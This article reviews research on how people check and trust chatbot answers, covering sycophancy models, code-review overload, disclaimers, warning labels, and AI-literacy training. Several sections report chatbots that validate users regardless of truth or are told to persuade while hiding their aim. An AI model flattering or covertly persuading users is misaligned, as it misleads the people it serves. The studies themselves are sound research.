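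Their reasoner follows Bayes' rule, adjusting the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicts the evidence. She picks a hypothesis h* at random, in proportion to how probable she thinks each one is given her initial evidence d₀, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and returns examples drawn from the world as it is, so over many exchanges she converges on the truth, provided it is among the hypotheses she considers. A sycophantic chatbot returns examples drawn as if h* were true, but she treats them as independent evidence and updates as usual.

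Suppose 100 people wonder whether their headaches come from coffee or from poor sleep, and the evidence so far makes coffee 60% likely. Sixty tell a chatbot they suspect coffee, and forty say they suspect sleep. The chatbot describes a case to each person, and 80% of the time the case fits that person's suspicion. Everyone assumes the case is a fair sample, which would point to the true cause 80% of the time. On average, 56 people see a case that points to coffee, and their confidence in coffee rises to 86%. The other 44 see a case that points to sleep, and their confidence in coffee falls to 27%. The group's average confidence in coffee is still 60%.

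Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. Averaged over the hypotheses people might name and the examples d₁ they might then see, the probability of any hypothesis h stays where it was:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The group's members grow more certain even though the group learns nothing. Someone who keeps naming coffee and sees ten cases, eight of them pointing to coffee, ends up more than 99.9% sure that coffee is to blame. After enough cases, about sixty people will be almost certain that it's coffee and about forty that it's sleep, whichever is true.

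The proof assumes the reasoner believes the examples come from the world and not from her own suggestion. If she knew the chatbot always chose examples to fit her hypothesis, she would realise that it would offer the same ones whether she was right or wrong, and she would disregard them. A warning about sycophancy could therefore protect an ideal reasoner from false confidence, but she would still have to get the evidence she came for elsewhere.

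Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants gave a guess and rated their confidence in it, and an AI agent running on GPT-5.1 supplied the next sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. Of the people who used GPT-5.1 with its ordinary behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the ordinary model and fell by 56.8 points with random numbers.

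The comparison with random numbers was exploratory. In a planned comparison, 8.4% of participants found the rule when the agent was told to confirm their guesses and 14.1% when it was told to contradict them, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on confidence was much clearer, as confidence rose 9.5 points in one group and fell 20.6 in the other. Participants had no other source to consult, so the experiment can't show how much a second opinion would have helped.

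### More output than people can review

People have limited time for checking, even when every check is worth making. If each check takes four minutes, someone with twenty minutes to spare can make five, whether she has asked the chatbot five questions or fifty.

Software companies are already running into this limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they take effect. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

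The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. Meanwhile, the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than similar changes by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers seem to have run short of time rather than decided that AI-written code needed less scrutiny.

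He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, as developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes. Reviewers may have dropped the checks that mattered least, or the automated reviews may have caught the same errors. But reversals are a crude measure that misses slow-growing problems, and the study covered one company with an unusually generous budget for AI tools.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report a milder version of the pattern in open-source AI projects. Among regular contributors, the amount of code submitted rose by a median of 183% between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and human reviewers left fewer comments per line. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8.1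 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. It may therefore have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-assisted changes.

### Checking without knowing the odds

To apply the rule, users need a value for p, which they rarely have. Lijo calculates how much evidence they would need, using a model in which people choose how long to check. In his example, a user loses 600 minutes to an uncaught error, spends 10 repairing a caught one, and takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Few people will do this for their questions about tax or medicine.

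In Lijo's model, a more accurate system doesn't necessarily reduce errors in the finished work. As the system improves, a well-informed user spends less time checking, so about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error until the system's own error rate falls below that level. The exact result depends on his assumption about how quickly people find errors, but it is plausible that users generally check better systems less.

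Underestimating the error rate p loses more time than overestimating it. If the true rate in Lijo's example is above 8.5%, a user who thinks it is a tenth of that saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra errors. A user who thinks the rate is ten times what it is wastes about 7 minutes. Overestimating loses less time here because the user only checks more and doesn't throw away right answers. Lijo tested the effects of overtrust only on AI reviewers. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when he told them the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%, and in none when he told them the true rate.

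People also don't calculate p × d × L every time they read an answer. Checking is partly a habit, and the research on attention in cockpits suggests that the habit weakens when people seldom find errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions checked facts less when they had access to AI, and did worse.

Illingworth himself asks for the original source of every number, and of every statement he intends to repeat, and then opens it. He says this sometimes leads him to useful work he had never read, a benefit the rule leaves out. He also learns a little more from each check about how often the system is wrong. Someone who adopts his habit will spend time checking many correct answers, but she won't have to recognise the wrong ones in advance.

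## What warnings and disclaimers change

A warning can prevent a mistake only if users see it, believe it, remember it when a doubtful answer appears, and then do something different. Researchers usually measure only the last of these steps. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, list 18 studies of how people use AI answers. Nearly all measured whether users relied on the answer, but only six examined whether they checked anything and two whether they became sceptical. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings about hallucinations have the weakest and most mixed effects. When such a warning fails, it is often unclear which step went wrong.

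### Seeing the notice

Many answers no longer contain a disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025 and looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included such a statement in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

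Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of these answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the drop appears smaller in their figures for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, still gave a disclaimer with 68.8% of chest X-rays and just over a quarter of the other images. That would put the average for the four models at roughly 10%.

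Patients may see more warnings than these figures suggest. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, and they used the companies' programming interfaces, which omit any notice an app shows under the chat box. But even the older disclaimers were a poor guide to danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. A patient who took the lack of a disclaimer as reassurance could have been badly misled.

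Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes Pataranutaporn's suggestion that companies may be trying to win trust as they compete for users. Developers may also have thought disclaimers were less necessary as the models improved, since the models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers.

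People in experiments usually notice warnings and disclaimers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the conversation and in a banner throughout it, and 97.8% remembered the label afterwards. The label had no detectable effect on persuasion. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot moved people 13.1 points towards its position with the label and 12.6 without it.

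### Telling people what they already know

The label may have failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one.

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may be redundant. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard ChatGPT notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, choosing between two conditions for each. They then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who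 did not see it.

The students in this trial relied little on ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show that the notice fails to reduce overreliance. Researchers measure advice-taking on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The students averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 for people in earlier research, so the notice had little reliance to reduce. The cases were also ambiguous, so a student who changed her diagnosis had not necessarily made a mistake.

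The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The notice could have halved the odds that a student would switch diagnoses, or more than doubled them. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. That difference could be due to chance, but the notice may have led some students to read the advice more critically.

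### Remembering the warning at the right moment

People tend to respond less and less to a signal that appears often but rarely matters, which is called habituation. A notice under every chatbot answer seems likely to cause it, since most of the answers are fine.

There is little direct evidence about chatbot notices. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), Todkar had 52 people read short passages of advice, some with a disclaimer and some without, and rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For passages about AI, the average rating was 3.11 out of 5 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Todkar attributes this to "banner blindness", meaning that people had learned to ignore the banner. But people who saw no disclaimer can't have been influenced by one, so the ratings probably measure something else. The participants' comments are more useful. One said the disclaimer made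 the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in what it said.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effects of the disclosures they tested may weaken with repetition. Participants in experiments like theirs usually see a warning once, minutes before they need it. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would see the same notice more than 3,000 times a year. If the effects do weaken, a warning would help a regular user less than these experiments suggest.

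Putting the reminder where people need it doesn't necessarily help either. In Skitka's study, the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference to the number of errors students made.

### Believing the warning and being influenced anyway

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that people were less willing to repair a conflict after discussing it with a sycophantic chatbot than with a non-sycophantic one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning banner could offset this effect. The warnings stayed on screen throughout the conversation, so participants are unlikely to have forgotten them.

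The 2,610 participants had each been in a common kind of dispute, such as one about excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. They discussed it in an eight-turn chat with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

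The table shows the difference between each group with a banner and the group without one, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect of interest. At that size, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

| Outcome | AI notice only | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
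|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

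The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, and all their effects in the first four rows were statistically significant. None of the banners significantly affected people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the conflict, which the researchers measured by asking people whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

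The result is more certain for willingness to repair the conflict than for belief in being right. With the longest warning, the 95% confidence interval for willingness excludes an improvement of more than 0.09. For belief in being right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings include reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, which would matter by the researchers' standard. The estimated reductions of 0.08 and 0.09 are also close to the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. The warnings clearly had little effect, but it is less clear that they changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than they changed its influence.

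Nobody knows who was at fault in these disputes. Some participants presumably had nothing to apologise for, and a warning that made them doubt themselves would not have helped them.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three explanations for the results:

- Warnings may affect how people judge the chatbot when they think about it, while sycophancy works through the feeling of being understood and cared for. They cite research in which flattery changed people's behaviour even when they recognised it as insincere.
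- A general warning may not seem personally relevant, because people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.
- Learning about a fault may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which can make them rely on it more.

The experiment gives some support to the first explanation, since neither explicit warning made people feel less understood or validated. The last explanation is harder to reconcile with the fall in trust.

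Warnings may also do little simply because they don't give users a better answer. A woman who learns that her chatbot flatters people can discount its approval of how she treated her sister, but she is left with the opinion she held before she asked, and she still doesn't know what her sister would say.

PPC Land reports that Chandra and colleagues (2026) modelled ideally rational users of a sycophantic chatbot and found that warnings did not fully protect them from being drawn into false beliefs. This seems to conflict with Batista and Griffiths's model, in which a reasoner who knew that the chatbot always chose examples to fit her hypothesis could disregard them. But real users learn from a banner only that a chatbot "may" agree with them, so they still have to guess whether it has done so this time.

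Marvel and Ju (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused.

### Warnings about persuasion

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that try to change people's minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, not yet peer reviewed, in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy and other political topics with chatbots. The chatbot argued against each participant's opinion, or took a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle of the scale. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can make honest mistakes but can also be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

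The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by an average of 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant further difference.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a similar reduction when they went beyond disclosing that the chatbot was AI and showed another group of participants its instructions, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to conceal its aim. The chatbot moved these participants only 6.3 points, about half as far as the others. They also said they had argued against it more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

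Orchinik and Rand's warnings roughly halved the chatbot's influence without significantly reducing people's trust in generative AI. The sycophancy warnings did almost the reverse, reducing trust in the chatbot with little effect on its influence. One possible reason is that resisting a political argument lets people keep their opinion, while resisting flattery may require them to admit they were wrong. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the disclosure worked differently for people who already favoured the policy, so their results don't directly support this explanation.

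Resisting a chatbot is only useful when the chatbot is misleading. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to correct the belief. Some participants first read a message that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the message included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

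On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one, so the message reduced persuasion by 28%. Without a message, 34.4% of people abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest one. People who saw that message also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, so they learned less despite paying attention.

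The message was closer to a political attack than to a safety notice, and a neutral warning might do less damage. A milder message, which said that AI models have biases that developers try to correct, reduced persuasion less than the partisan ones did. But a fall in persuasion is not enough to call a warning successful. Orchinik and Rand chose topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results can't show whether the warned participants ended up with more accurate beliefs. The researchers leave the effect on useful persuasion to future research.

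### Warier but no more accurate

A good warning helps people reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two questions that asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a pictured jar. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with uncertain words highlighted, and some in a form that made them work out the recommended answer themselves.

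All three measures could reduce overreliance, but people generally made less use of good advice as well. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. This may be because people who doubt an answer can reread an LSAT question and test the reasoning, but can't count jellybeans hidden behind others. If so, a disclaimer helps most when people can check the answer. This explanation is speculative, since each person answered only two questions of each kind. But Bo and colleagues also cite a study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance in a classroom, where they may also be able to work through the answer.

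Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried urging people to be sceptical. Their 131 participants classified 216 images, first alone and later with advice that they believed came from an AI system. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes into two types. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 45%, and then recovered. Everyone learned beforehand that the system could make errors. One group also heard that human intuition was a useful indicator of those errors, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system.

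| | Extra instruction to be sceptical | General information only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Accepted correct advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Classified the image correctly | 79.2% | 79.4% |

The last row follows from the researchers' counts, because rejecting wrong advice meant choosing the correct category. In an analysis that adjusted for how well people had done alone, those who received the extra instruction gained slightly less from correct advice, and there was no clear evidence that wrong advice harmed them less. Results were better with the instruction in only one of the four versions of the experiment. Both groups already knew that the system could fail, so the experiment tests extra emphasis rather than a first warning.

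Participants did notice the errors. They trusted the advice less as it got worse, and their trust did not fully return when the advice improved, according to TRR 318, the Paderborn University research programme that includes the study.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute (2026), reports more encouraging results for warnings. With help from an AI system, participants decided from images of tissue whether each patient had a fictional disease, based on which of two cell colours was more common. They then classified more images without help. People can do this task well on their own, but the AI system was consistently wrong about some images, so anyone who followed it could learn its mistake and keep making it.

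In the first experiment, participants read either that the AI system was wrong 20% of the time or that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but participants who read the first were less likely to follow the system's mistakes and to adopt them as their own. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias that participants picked up from the system. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI advice from the start. Participants who had both the AI system and a warning still made more errors than this group.

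### Labels on particular claims

Fact-check labels on social media posts are more effective than most AI disclaimers. Martel and Rand (2024), cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that the labels reduce belief in false content and sharing of it, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. The important difference is that someone has already examined the claim and found a problem, so the reader only has to take the label seriously, without having to suspect an error, find a source and check the claim against it.

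A label of this kind also tells her something about the particular claim. By Bayes' rule, a label changes the odds that an answer is wrong as follows:

odds after seeing the label = odds before × P(label | wrong) / P(label | right)

A disclaimer appears on every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help a user tell which answers are wrong. A newcomer can learn from it that the system makes mistakes, but once she knows that, it doesn't change the odds that the answer in front of her is wrong. If a label appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, a labeled answer is more likely to be wrong than an unlabeled one, so she knows which answers to check first.

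Chatbot companies can't simply copy this system. Fact-checkers can examine a post that a million people will see, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and no person checks it before she reads it. Sycophancy is even harder to label than misinformation because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, it concerns how users see themselves rather than a claim about the outside world, so there may be no false claim to label.

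Companies could instead warn people about the kinds of questions a system often gets wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail detected more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of tasks. For instance, a notice that a chatbot often miscounts objects in pictures would give a user a reason to check its count of the chairs in a photograph but not its translation of a menu. The evidence for such warnings is still limited, and companies would have to revise them whenever a new model failed on different kinds of questions.

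Sharma and colleagues also want medical disclaimers to vary with the seriousness of the case and the likelihood that the user will misunderstand the answer. A stronger disclaimer on a question about chest pain might persuade someone to call a doctor. But it would mainly indicate how much is at stake, and an answer about a serious condition isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong than one about a mild rash.

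## What training, experience and penalties change

Many people's only preparation for an AI system's mistakes is a short notice under a chat box. Pilots, by contrast, practise with automated systems before relying on them, some doctors take courses on AI, and a court can fine a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist. If anyone can learn to compensate for predictable failures, these groups should be among the first to do so.

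### What helped in simulators

Skitka and colleagues (2000) reported in *Automation bias and errors* that explaining automation bias to students in the flight simulator reduced their errors of commission (following wrong instructions) but not their errors of omission (missing events the aid didn't announce). The explanation included advice to keep monitoring the gauges when the aid was silent. That advice is harder to follow than advice to check an instruction. A wrong instruction appears at a particular moment, so a student who remembers the lesson knows when to check the gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts her to look, and she has to keep scanning every gauge as if she had no aid. Omissions were also less common, so the training had less room to reduce them. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

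In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had participants supervise a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though the training did not completely eliminate insufficient checking. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked little, so this kind of training should reduce errors of commission. Checking diagnoses more carefully would not reveal a fault that the aid never reported.

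Chatbot users experience failures too, but they learn only from the ones they notice. A trainer can deliberately include a wrong diagnosis and then reveal it, while a user who never discovers that an answer was false will remember it as a success. A year of ordinary use could therefore leave someone trusting the system more than its accuracy justifies.

### Physicians with twenty hours of AI training

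In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts (the requests that users type) and how to evaluate the answers critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. A random half saw the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw them with errors that the researchers had planted in three cases. *Trust or Verify*, the trial's protocol, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

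Three physicians who did not know who had received which advice then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

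These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of bad information, not automation bias. Any doctor who gives advice some weight will do worse with bad advice than with good, whether it comes from a chatbot, a colleague or a textbook. The trial also had no group without access to the recommendations, so it cannot show how much the good advice helped or the flawed set hurt. If the physicians would have scored 75% by themselves, good advice raised their scores by about ten points and the flawed set lowered them by less than two. If they would have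 scored 85%, good advice made no difference and the flawed set accounts for the whole gap between the groups.

The remedy depends on why the physicians followed the wrong advice. If they ignored evidence in the case notes that they would otherwise have used, better checking habits could help. If they weighed the advice against the evidence and found it convincing, they mainly needed better advice. Skitka's flight experiments avoid this ambiguity because the students knew that their gauges were always right and could see that the readings contradicted the aid.

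Qazi and colleagues' trial shows that 20 hours of AI literacy training did not make the planted errors harmless. It can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. It is unknown whether such training improves diagnosis when a language model is available, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which describes a trial with 60 physicians who had all received AI training.

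### Lessons in schools

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year Estonian school students eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a short general introduction to ChatGPT.

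Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group. With so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of 25 percentage points. The clearer effect was that students who read the longer text rejected more of the correct solutions, 36.8% compared with 19.1%. Overall, they made the right decision about ChatGPT's solution 57.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% in the other group.

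The experiment may exaggerate how much harm the text did. Students who declined ChatGPT's solution had to choose from a list of four other answers, which did not include ChatGPT's. A student who declined a correct solution because she wanted to work the puzzle out herself could no longer get it right, and the researchers counted her decision as underreliance.

Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the text, so the results describe people who read it. When a company publishes a guide to its chatbot, its users also include people who skip the guide.

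Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, which they may already have known. They also didn't spend more time deciding whether to accept a solution.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments. Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and Chiang and Yin found that a short caution about a system's accuracy on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Neither experiment used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and users may trust a fluent chatbot differently from a simulated system.

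In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Without telling the pupils, the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts, so that the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

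Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they used one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Both groups used the good prompts at similar rates (74.4% and 79.2%), so the workshop pupils hadn't become suspicious of everything. The workshop pupils' final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 10.3 for the others.

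| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson | A text, read for 4.3 minutes on average | A two-hour workshop |
| Practice with a chatbot | None | Yes, in small groups |
| Students in the analysis | 36, aged 18 to 19 | 116, aged 13 to 15 |
| Who received the lesson | Individual students, chosen at random | Whole classes, according to the timetable |
| Test | Accept or reject ChatGPT's solutions, right after reading | Solve problems with a chatbot, two days later |
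| Wrong or poor material accepted | 48.7% with the lesson, 55.9% without | 51.5% with the lesson, 66.7% without |
| Right or good material rejected | 36.8% with the lesson, 19.1% without | 25.6% with the lesson, 20.8% without |

The longer lesson and the practice may explain the better result, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Classes in the French school may have differed in science ability before the workshop. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who attended it but missed the test, and 19 pupils who did not finish all six problems. The comparison group had no other lesson in place of the workshop, so any two hours spent working with a chatbot might have helped as much.

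The tests also measured different skills. The Estonian students had to find a mistake in a mathematical argument, which is hard for someone who can't solve the puzzle. The French pupils could do well by noticing that a prompt left something out, a skill they had practised on other subjects. Clerc and colleagues say they did not study whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, noticed sycophancy or knew when not to use AI. The workshop therefore provides little evidence on whether schools can teach people to check important facts elsewhere, which is the most common advice.

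Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils about their attitudes to AI, their trust in it and how well they knew it. The pupils' answers had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems. A school that wants to know whether a lesson has worked would have to watch pupils use a chatbot, because a questionnaire may measure only how competent they feel.

Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tried teaching people which health questions to ask a chatbot. They analysed responses from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw a set of images, and some saw neither. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to ask ChatGPT about various health problems. For higher-risk problems,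 the average was 3.12 without any teaching, 2.69 with the images and 2.42 with the animation. The teaching made no difference for lower-risk problems.

A good lesson should produce this kind of selectivity, but Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, not behaviour. A man who plans to ask a doctor about a numb arm may still ask ChatGPT if it happens at two in the morning. The trial also doesn't show how well people would judge ChatGPT's answers.

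### Years in the profession

Knowledge of the subject might protect people better than knowledge of AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

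| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The figures don't show how well each group would have done without suggestions, so the experienced radiologists may have been more sceptical of the AI system or just better at reading mammograms. Wrong suggestions were common, at 12 in 40, so the results don't show how radiologists would respond to a system that rarely fails.

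Professionals can also learn that a system is wrong by seeing how their decisions turn out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians the chance to do so in two online experiments. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. An AI system had labelled half the 60 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

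The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two rates, or 50 on a scale from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

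| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Drug works: average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Drug is useless: average rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians relied on the AI system's labels when deciding whom to treat, and after 60 patients they still thought the drug worked better for those labeled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug worked.

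The physicians' own decisions helped make the labels look right. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, she would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, because she had given the drug to more people in the first. To discover that the labels were wrong, she had to compare only the patients she had treated, who recovered at the same rate in both groups.

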